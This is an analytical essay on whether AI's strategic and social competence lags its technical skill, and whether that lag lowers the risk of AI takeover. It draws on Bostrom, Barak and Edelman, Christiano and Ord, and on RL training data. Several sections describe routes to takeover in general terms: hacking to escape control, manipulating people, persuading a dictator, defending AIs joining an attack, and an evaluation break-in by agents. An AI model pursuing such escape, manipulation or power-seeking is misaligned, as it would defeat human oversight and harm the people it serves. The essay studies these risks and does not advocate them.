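# Does AI's strategic and social skill lag behind its technical skill, and would that limit the risk of takeover?

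## The argument and the terms it uses

By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. But people who gave them open-ended work still reported weak judgment. This contrast matters to a debate about AI takeover. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Takeover is the worse case in which those systems end up with decisive power over humanity. Some people argue that an AI would need long-range strategy, political judgment and social skill to take over, and that developers will find these much harder to train than mathematics or programming. If they are right, AI may for a time be superhuman at proofs, code and hacking but not good enough at strategy to take over.

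The most famous technical result came on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The communities around Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. In programming, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February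 2025.

The same account reports that Claude can work out a method once a person supplies the goal, but that "large performance gaps persist" in both engineering and research when the model has to choose the goal. In November, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's newest model was often expert but uneven in taste and judgment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, which hints at a similar weakness. This is only indirect evidence about AI's limits, because AI agents there already work six hours for every hour an employee works, and managers may want people with judgment to supervise them.

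Even within mathematics, the amount of human direction varies a lot. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). That work took months, but most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A person may still have to choose the approach to the hardest problems, but plenty of new mathematics no longer needs that guidance.

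### Five steps and their objections

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related case in a 2022 essay. In its simplest form, the argument has five steps, and each faces a serious objection.

1. An AI could take over only with strategic and social competence at least equal to that of the most capable human groups.
   - Objection: a system that can break into the computers people depend on may not need to outwit anyone, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

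2. That competence resists verifiable rewards, meaning training signals that a program can compute reliably.
   - Objection: developers can build negotiations, markets and forecasting contests whose results a program scores.

3. AI improves fastest where rewards are verifiable.
   - Objection: training on mathematics and code may improve reasoning in general, so that strategy rises with them although nobody trains it directly.

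4. So there will be a gap, a period in which AI exceeds the best humans in technical skill but not in strategic and social competence.
   - Objection: the gap could close quickly, because AI that speeds up AI research also speeds up the search for ways to train whatever is missing.

5. The risk of takeover is lower during the gap.
   - Objection: thousands of fast copies with superhuman hacking skill may make up for the ordinary judgment of each one.

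*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay from February 2025, clearly states the claim that takeover needs strategy. It places the danger at "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, and holds that AI will not pose existential risks before agents reach the human level at such action. But it expects the risks to follow soon after that point, and it treats projects to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents as especially worrying. It also considers a version of the training problem in which an AI that improved itself in a very fast research loop would have to learn about people without live contact with them, and might never become a superhuman strategist that way. The essay calls this implausible. One reader replied that even a strategically gifted agent would have only a limited advantage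 at first, because its human opponents would be using AI too.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The argument predicts such rapid progress on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score, but a single task of this type cannot show that progress is slower elsewhere.

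Statements from AI companies also give some support to the idea that the gap will be short. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a similar trend at Anthropic. Neither report shows that AI has found a way to train strategic judgment. Faster research might widen the gap for a while if it mostly yields better mathematics and code.

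### Two tasks, and how a model learns them

Technical skill is skill at tasks whose results a person or program can check quickly, such as fixing a bug that sometimes makes an online shop charge a customer twice. Suppose a model advises the sponsors of a housing bill in a legislature of 99 members. The bill needs 50 votes to pass, 41 members favour it at the start, and the vote is eight months away. The model needs strategic competence, which is skill at choosing and adjusting plans over months or years, against other actors, when outcomes are uncertain. It also needs social competence, which covers modelling, persuading, bargaining with, deceiving and organising people or other agents.

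Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm corrects it each time towards what the writer actually wrote. That writing includes code, political memoirs, legislative debates and manuals on bargaining, so pretraining gives a model some knowledge of both tasks before anyone trains it on either. Slow progress in later training therefore produces a gap only if this knowledge leaves the model well short of the best human strategists. Reading about how to hold nine wavering members together is different from having done it, and experiments are needed to measure how different.

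Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. One complete attempt, from start to reward, is an episode. Say the model makes 64 attempts at fixing the shop's bug, and a program runs the shop's tests on each. Six attempts pass and score 1, and the other 58 score 0. In one common method, the algorithm subtracts the average score (6/64, or about 0.09) from each attempt's score, which gives about +0.91 for each pass and about −0.09 for each failure. The algorithm then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers, and moves on to the next bug. If all 64 attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug.

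The test result here is a verifiable reward. SWE-bench, a standard programming test, works the same way. A model receives a real codebase and bug report, and has to write a change that passes the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Formal proof is an even clearer example. As the Lean community blog explains, once experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, several independent programs could confirm, without anyone having to understand the argument, that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement.

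The housing vote is also verifiable in a narrow sense, because a program can read a tally of 52 to 47 as easily as a test log. The loose version of the argument, that no program can check success in politics, is therefore wrong about this case. One of the real obstacles is the horizon, the time or number of steps between an action and the result that decides its score. For the bug, the horizon may be minutes. A promise made to a committee chair in the first week of the campaign is scored eight months later, after hundreds of other moves, and by then a scandal on the other side may have shifted three votes. Even when the bill passes, it is hard to work out which earlier actions helped or hurt, a problem called credit assignment.

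Developers also cannot run the same campaign 64 times from the same starting point, because legislators remember what happened last time. With a single campaign, the average is that campaign's own score, so the averaging method above gives a difference of zero. Other methods compare the score with a learned estimate of what to expect, but a good estimate needs many past campaigns. The tally also leaves out what the sponsors gave away to win, and they may have wrecked the coalition they needed for the next bill.

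Transfer occurs when training on one kind of task improves a model at another. If fixing ten thousand bugs also made a model better at predicting what an undecided legislator will accept, the argument would be much weaker. With little transfer, heavy training on checkable tasks should produce jagged capability, meaning that a model is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others that seem no harder. Human intuition about which tasks are harder may also be wrong. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who appears in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that AI works through non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. On that view, a model could pass a negotiation exam and still bargain badly, or fail the exam and bargain well.

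### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who make the argument often treat three claims as one: that AI's strategic and social skills lag now, that they will keep lagging, and that the lag protects humanity. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

Anthropic's remark about choosing goals and Mollick's experience both suggest that AI's strategic and social skills now lag behind its technical skill, but neither involved opponents who fight back, as the housing bill's would. More direct tests measure how well models play negotiation, deception and crisis games, how well they do at forecasting, business and research over long periods, and how well they persuade people.

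The prediction that AI's strategic and social skills will keep lagging is about training, and Anthropic gives reasons on both sides. More computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Or that judgment might be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The company's own data give some support to the second view. Its staff collected 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the idea from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the idea from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But on another 127 moments, at which the researcher's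 next move was already strong, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. The rise is decent evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step in a technical investigation, but much weaker evidence about their ability to run an eight-month campaign against organised opposition. That ability depends on whether developers can train strategy in simulated settings, whether training in mathematics and code transfers to social reasoning, and how quickly AI-assisted research could close any remaining gap.

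Even a large and lasting lag might give no protection against takeover. That depends on which skills a takeover needs, whether AI systems can escape control with little strategy, and whether speed and many copies make up for merely ordinary judgment. It also depends on what the AI is compared with. An AI that hacks better than any human but plans badly is probably less dangerous than one that hacks equally well and plans like a great statesman. It may still be far more dangerous than the AI of a few years earlier, which could do neither. The five steps support only the first comparison, so even if all five are true, the risk of takeover could rise throughout the lag.

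## Which strategic and social skills a takeover would need

The first step of the argument is that a takeover needs strategic and social competence, but that phrase is too loose to test. An assessor needs a list of separate skills and some way to tell whether an AI has each one. The best-known list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* named six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains what each is for. The six can be roughly sorted by how quickly anyone can check them, though Bostrom did not do this himself.

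| Superpower | Use in a takeover | What a quick check can cover | What takes months or years to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Whether the attacker got in | Whether the intrusion stays hidden |
| Intelligence amplification | Making the AI itself more capable | Speed of training code, test scores | Whether a new research direction pays off |
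| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Proofs, simulations, some laboratory tests | Whether a weapon or factory works at scale |
| Economic productivity | Money | Profit on a trade or a finished contract | Whether a company outlasts its competitors |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering people's choices | Whether one person agrees to one request | Whether a coalition holds |
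| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Results in a game with fixed rules | Whether a plan works against real opponents |

Hacking and much of intelligence amplification are technical skills, and strategizing is clearly not. The other three include both technical and non-technical skills. So while AI's strategic and social skills lag behind its technical ones, an AI might have about half the skills on Bostrom's list.

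Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that hacks better than any one person may still lack the hacking superpower. But an AI may not need all six superpowers. If it is very good at AI research, it might be able to build the social skills it lacks. A contributor to the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with a lot of money and ordinary human social skill could probably recruit the researchers it needs, and that it could get the money by hacking. If technical skill can make up for other missing skills in this way, the first step of the argument is too strong as it stands, although hiring help takes time and leaves traces.

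In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) studied prediction, a narrow task that statisticians already understand, because hacking and social manipulation both depend partly on predicting what a network or a person will do. An ideal predictor assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to update it on data. It can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better priors, or getting better data. Benthall argues that accuracy and speed have hard limits, that an agent cannot intelligently improve its priors without data, and that data has to come from outside, so an AI could not become a great judge of people just by thinking. That seems right, but a limit on accuracy offers little protection unless humans are already close to it, and pretraining gives models an enormous amount of data about people before they interact with anyone.

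### Skill, circumstances and resources

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the February 2025 essay on "strategically superhuman" agents, gets closer to something an assessor could test. Its human models are world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. It breaks their skill into at least three components:

1. accurate models and predictions of the world, especially of individual people and groups
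2. social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
3. robust planning and resource acquisition over years, with the ability to adjust plans as things change

The list of skills an AI would need for a takeover can be short, because it could delegate many tasks. For example, if it couldn't turn a Rubik's cube itself, it could pay or persuade someone to do it.

An assessor could test each component on the housing bill. For prediction, the assessor asks the model on the first day how likely each of the 58 members who do not yet favour the bill is to vote yes, and scores the answers after the vote. For social skill, the assessor records how many of the 58 the model wins over and what it promises them in return. For planning, experienced campaign managers could judge how well the model changes course after a scandal in the fifth month. Prediction is by far the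 easiest to measure, because one campaign yields 58 predictions but only one outcome for the whole plan. The predictions are not independent, though, since members follow each other.

Readers challenged the essay's central claim that existential risk will come no sooner than strategically human-level agents. One pointed out that if AI helps people plan better, the best human groups will improve too, and AI might never overtake them however powerful it becomes. The author agreed that the standard for human-level strategy moves, as it did when crowdfunding made new kinds of coordination possible, and that humanity could in principle stay safe by keeping ahead. But the author had little hope of this, because an AI could adopt most of the tools that strengthen its opponents. Brain implants and genetically enhanced children would be exceptions.

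Another reader imagined an agent with bad goals and hardly any money, running on a laptop, and doubted that humanity would have lost in that case. The author replied that such an agent is not strategically superhuman, because the term refers to what an agent can do in its actual situation with its actual resources. The reader still thought strategy alone would not achieve much, but granted that an agent with superhuman strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

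The author's reply makes the central claim hard to test. If strategic ability includes resources and access, an AI that seized power purely by hacking would count as strategically superhuman because it had won. The claim that AI becomes dangerous only once it has strategic ability would then be close to true by definition. Assessors should therefore record skill and resources separately.

### Long horizons and the AI chief executive

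Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that AI will have the least advantage in strategy. They separate goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Software, a bridge design and a choice of stocks for next week all serve short-term goals, because people can evaluate each on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Long-term goals, such as maximising a company's value over ten years or taking over the world, need a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

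One reader objected that science needs long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and nobody could be sure it was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The objection is fair, but it does not distinguish how long the work takes from how long people must wait to judge it. A proof may take years to find, but a program can check it quickly once someone has written it in Lean. Barak and Edelman's argument is about the wait to judge the work, so long technical projects do not refute it.

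Barak and Edelman say that loss of control requires two things. A powerful AI with long-term goals must exist, which they accept for the sake of argument. In several key domains, AIs with long-term goals must also be far more useful than AIs without them. They doubt this second condition because they think skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one looks. Detailed weather models beat simple rules for days or weeks ahead, but beyond that the extra computation adds very little. They expect the same to be true of companies and countries, since so many unpredictable people interact in them.

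The returns to accuracy could fall quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that errors in a strategist's picture of the legislature double every two months. A rival whose starting picture is 16 times as accurate will reach the same level of error four doublings later, and can therefore predict eight months further ahead. To gain another eight months, the rival would need a starting picture 256 times as accurate as the strategist's.

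Intelligence can help a strategist in ways other than prediction. A campaign manager who cannot predict events months ahead can still reassess the situation every day and respond better than the other side. An AI could also favour plans that work in many possible futures, such as gathering money, access and allies. Diminishing returns to prediction are a good reason to doubt elaborate schemes that unfold over years, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could have any strategic advantage. Another reader of the essay also noted that an AI has to find only one elaborate scheme that works.

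Barak and Edelman illustrate their view by comparing two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. The AI engineers help a lot because people can grade what they make. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share, and the human chief executive can check that reasoning. An AI chief executive would add much more only if it found strategies that no short explanation could justify. A chess engine's queen sacrifice can be such a strategy if fully explaining it requires a vast tree of moves and replies. The company's board would have to follow such an executive blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this or that such strategies pay off outside games. They add that an AI of this kind is harder to train because the rewards come late.

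They are also sceptical about social manipulation, noting that superior intelligence is little help in getting a dog to give up a bone. But legislators, unlike dogs, weigh arguments and accept deals as part of their job.

### What the Swedish data can show

Barak and Edelman's evidence about human leaders comes from Sweden, where for decades the army tested almost every man at about age 18. They use average scores from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), on a scale from 1 to 9 with an average of about 5.

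| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |

Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leading companies or countries. If it were, they reason, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders score below doctors, although the heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors do.

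*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median head of a large company had scored above 83% of men on cognitive ability and above 92% on a psychologist's rating of "noncognitive ability", which covers qualities such as social maturity, persistence and emotional stability. In the paper's estimate of how much each trait mattered for becoming a chief executive, noncognitive ability received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Even together, these traits did not single out the people at the top. For every large-company head, more than 100 other men in corporate management had a better combination of traits than the median head but never ran a large company. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company heads received.

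Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman that the Swedish scores show almost nothing about long-term planning. He argued that competent chief executives are quite clever, even if few are at the extreme. Different cognitive abilities correlate only modestly, so the people who are best at one are rarely the best at another. Chief executives also rely on a lot of experience, and companies do not always appoint whoever would perform best. Christiano thought their high pay and the way their skills carry over between companies were some evidence that cognitive ability has major effects on how well companies perform.

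Arithmetic supports his point about extremes. Suppose leadership ability and test scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3 (a made-up figure). People three standard deviations above average in leadership would then score, on average, only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above average on the test, which is roughly what the heads of large Swedish companies score. Those executives could therefore be superb leaders, partly because of their cognitive ability, without having extreme test scores.

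The weight on height also suggests that these data describe whom companies appoint rather than who plans best. Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, but find this implausible because companies pay so much for the ones they have. The data also come from Swedish conscripts, so they don't cover abilities far beyond the human range, where a superhuman AI would be. They do support the narrower conclusion that reasoning tests are a poor guide to leadership, so an AI's scores on them don't establish its strategic competence.

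### Humans with AI on their side

Barak and Edelman argue more convincingly that a hostile AI would have to beat future humans helped by AIs with short-term goals. Those AIs could write provably secure software, monitor other AIs and detect misinformation. They could also help with strategy. Forethought's *Design sketches* describes tools that might eventually make general forecasting as scientific as weather forecasting. If the housing bill's sponsors had such a tool, the bill's opponents would probably have one too.

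Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal. He put the chance of AI takeover at around 10–20%. But he thought Barak and Edelman greatly underestimated how hard defence would be. He argued that if AI is superhuman at short tasks, people will come to rely on it to contain other AI, and that if alignment problems are widespread, these defending AIs may join the attack. Human societies restrain criminals with the help of people who mostly want society to keep working, but Christiano feared a society in which AIs do almost all the work, including the policing, and do not care whether humans flourish.

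Barak and Edelman hope that developers could extract safe short-term parts from an AI with long-term goals. Christiano saw no convincing example of this, and he described ways that training on short tasks could produce long-term goals. His objection still allows a comparison with AI-aided humans, but an assessor should count an AI's abilities on the human side only if there is some evidence that the AI would stay loyal in a conflict.

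### Whether intelligence brings power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, questions an assumption behind most of the debate so far, that a good enough strategist would gain power. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Patel conceded that he had defined power instead. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together, and a model does not acquire these by getting better at code.

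Patel still expects AI to become powerful. He argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, without any single AI outthinking the world.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related objection to Bostrom, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom reasoned that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but without the kind of power humans have over other animals.

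Some of Patel's readers thought he had shown only that power depends on other things besides intelligence. Charisma and a taste for risk may help someone become president, but an IQ of 70 would presumably rule it out. Another reader argued that human groups have to combine different people's talents, since a brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics and a gifted politician may not know what physics makes possible, whereas one AI could have both talents and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That may well be true eventually, but no AI would have both talents while strategic and social skill still lagged behind technical skill.

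A more immediate difficulty for Patel's view is that an AI might act through someone who already has authority. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware, which gives it a reason to seek influence over people. In one of the paper's examples, the AI persuades a dictator to act on its behalf in exchange for technological or political advantages. This bargain would take some social skill, but surely much less than building a mass movement.

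The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, gives a different reason to expect weak strategy, arguing that a powerful AI may be an "idiot savant". All people have mental flaws and all complex software has bugs, so advanced AI will probably have flaws too. Developers will remove the ones that harm its intended work but miss many of the others. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories didn't harm his chess, and an AI could likewise excel at its job while being badly wrong about something a takeover depends on. Experiments might not correct the mistake, because a reasoner who starts out almost certain that the earth is flat can explain away each new photograph as part of a conspiracy. titotal also expects any takeover plan to include steps that an AI cannot work out by calculation alone, such as guessing a password from someone's chat messages on the first try. The AI would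 have to experiment, and its failures could alert people.

One commenter replied that companies will want AI that can plan strategically, influence people, handle cybersecurity and run large organisations. The skills for these jobs overlap with those needed for a takeover far more than skill at chess overlaps with good judgement about conspiracy theories. The commenter added that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in almost every area. Another commenter expected specialisation to persist, so that a rogue AI would face specialists better than itself in each field. titotal's argument is strongest for an AI trained mostly on code and proofs, and it weakens as companies learn to train AI for management and negotiation.

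### A checklist for an assessor

Claims such as "AI is superhuman at persuasion" and "AI is a poor strategist" leave out most of what an assessor needs to know. Adding five details makes them specific enough to compare with the skills a takeover would need.

| Entry | What to write down | Example from the housing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | One narrow skill and the result that would demonstrate it | Predicting each member's vote |
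| Human standard | An average adult, a professional, the best individual or the best organised group | A campaign team that regularly wins close votes |
| Opponent | Who resists, what AI they use and whether it would stay loyal | A well-funded opposition with its own forecasting tools |
| Resources | Money, computing power, access and authority at the start | The sponsors' budget and contacts, but no power to sign a deal |
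| Horizon | How long until anyone can judge the result, and how often the AI can change course | Eight months, with changes every week |

A model that beats law students in a one-hour bargaining exercise has shown that it can bargain against amateurs with equal resources when the result is known within the hour. This is weak evidence that it could outmanoeuvre a government for two years. A test can also make an AI look safer than it is, because the AI might start a real attempt with far greater advantages than the test allowed. For example, Barak and Edelman's two companies seem to start as equals, but an AI that already controlled its opponent's computers could win even if it were a worse strategist than the human chief executive.

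## Why strategic judgment is hard to train

The second step of the argument is that strategic and social competence is hard to train with verifiable rewards. A program can read the tally of the housing vote, but the tally is a poor training signal because months of work produce only one result, which comes at the end and depends a lot on luck.

### Sparse: one bit per attempt

Philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL. A token is the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step. The paper measures learning in bits. An outcome that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a model can learn more from a surprising result than from one that was almost certain.

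An attempt with a pass/fail reward passes with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. On average it therefore carries

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so the curve peaks at a 50% success rate, where H = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. Each of the 64 attempts at the online shop's bug, six of which passed, carried about 0.45 bits. At a 1% success rate, an attempt carries 0.08 bits.

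Pretraining provides much more information. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens to choose from, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, but Ord estimates that each one still provides about 3 bits late in pretraining. As a rough check, he estimates that GPT-4's roughly 10¹² parameters can store perhaps 3 × 10¹³ bits. Dividing that by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens also gives 3 bits per token.

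In RL, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before the program scores its answer, and the score gives it at most one bit of information. The first version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000, so both received less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote around a million tokens for each software task that takes a person about an hour and a half, which brings the figure below 1 bit per million. On these numbers, a token of pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of RL, and about 3 million times as much on the longer tasks. Ord himself gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. In the housing campaign, a model that wrote 100,000 tokens a day for 240 days would produce 24 million tokens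 and receive at most one bit.

Ord cautions that the figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Developers can score partial success, which could carry more than one bit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way. He adds that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters. His best guess is that RL has still done so well because its gains are deep but narrow, which experiments on transfer can test.

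The difference in value may matter most. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a blogger who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, notes that RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining practically never does. It argues that this is because everything in the RL signal concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to any one task. If the number of bits were decisive, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should beat RL, but in practice it does worse. The blogger accepts, however, that a few bits can change a model only a little. RL works when the model already succeeds some of the time, and developers put a lot of effort into extra pretraining on suitable examples to get it there.

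A few hundred results might therefore considerably improve a model that can already run a decent campaign, but would barely improve one that nearly always loses to serious opponents.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord also estimated how much computing power RL needs, using charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times as much computing power to think about each problem, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%, but with 100 times as much RL training, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had started with so little RL. By November 2025, Ord reckoned, they had scaled it up about a million-fold, and another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost of training by a million.

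Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that a few points on a company's charts are weak evidence. Better algorithms can change the slope, and in one set of smaller experiments an improved method more than doubled it. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It agrees with Ord that much of RL's benefit comes from letting models use longer chains of thought, but adds that RL has also let models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of thinking.

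Epoch AI seems to have the stronger argument for mathematics and code, where progress stayed fast through 2026. But neither side's charts cover anything like a political campaign, and cheaper computing does not provide more elections to learn from.

### Delayed: long chains of steps

In 2022, Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect long tasks to be especially hard to train. If each step might lead to a dead end and the reward comes only after the last step, the chance of getting a meaningful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step has a 2% chance of ruining the attempt, the share of attempts that survive n steps is 0.98ⁿ.

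| Steps | Attempts that avoid ruin | Expected survivors among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 52 |
| 100 | 13% | 8.5 |
| 250 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.003 |

When a task takes 100 steps, a batch of 64 attempts still contains eight or nine worth comparing, but at 500 steps developers would have to run about 24,000 attempts to expect one.

Reductions in the risk per step also compound. If the risk falls from 2% to 0.2%, 37% of 500-step attempts survive. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to accuracy. By its formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. The paper's experiments show that real models are not equally accurate at every step and can sometimes correct their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

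When Barak and Edelman wrote, RL had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings. DeepSeek has since used it to train R1 to reason in chains of up to 32,000 tokens. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, did so at tasks of about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If an attempt took a million tokens and each had even a 0.01% chance of ruining it, practically no attempt would succeed. But most mistakes in code don't ruin the attempt, because a test fails and the model reads the error message and tries something else.

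RL has also taught models to complete long tasks they couldn't do before. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents could do more than the original model could over repeated tries. The original model gave a reasonably high probability to each action the trained agent took, but an extremely low probability to the whole sequence. RL had apparently taught the agents to combine moves the model could already make. A campaign manager's skill may also lie partly in combining familiar moves, such as phone calls, compromises and delays.

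Models can still fail at long tasks even when a program scores every part. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) tested 17 leading models on tasks that took agents an average of 89 minutes. The best model passed 28.3% of the time and the average model 6.4%. Agents often ran out of time after partial progress, or stopped early because they had checked their own work badly.

Some of this difficulty comes from giving the reward only at the end. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial mathematics problems of adjustable length. In one version the model earned a reward only for the right final answer, while in another it also earned credit for each intermediate result that appeared in a reference solution.

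| Length of problem | Success before RL | After RL on final answers only | After RL with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

Training on final answers worked very well for short problems but hardly at all for longer ones. Giving partial credit recovered much of the loss. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Under a standard method, the model learned nothing from more than 73% of attempts, including many that partly succeeded. Rewarding milestones raised the share of useful attempts from 23.7% to 82.0%.

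Developers could give a campaign partial credit too, perhaps for each promise of support. But the method Fu and colleagues used depends on features of mathematics that politics lacks. It needs a reference solution, and it works only if progress is permanent, as it is when a lemma has been proved. A legislator who promises a vote in March can withdraw the promise in June. A model that earned credit for promises might learn to collect them early and carelessly, and so provoke the other side into organising.

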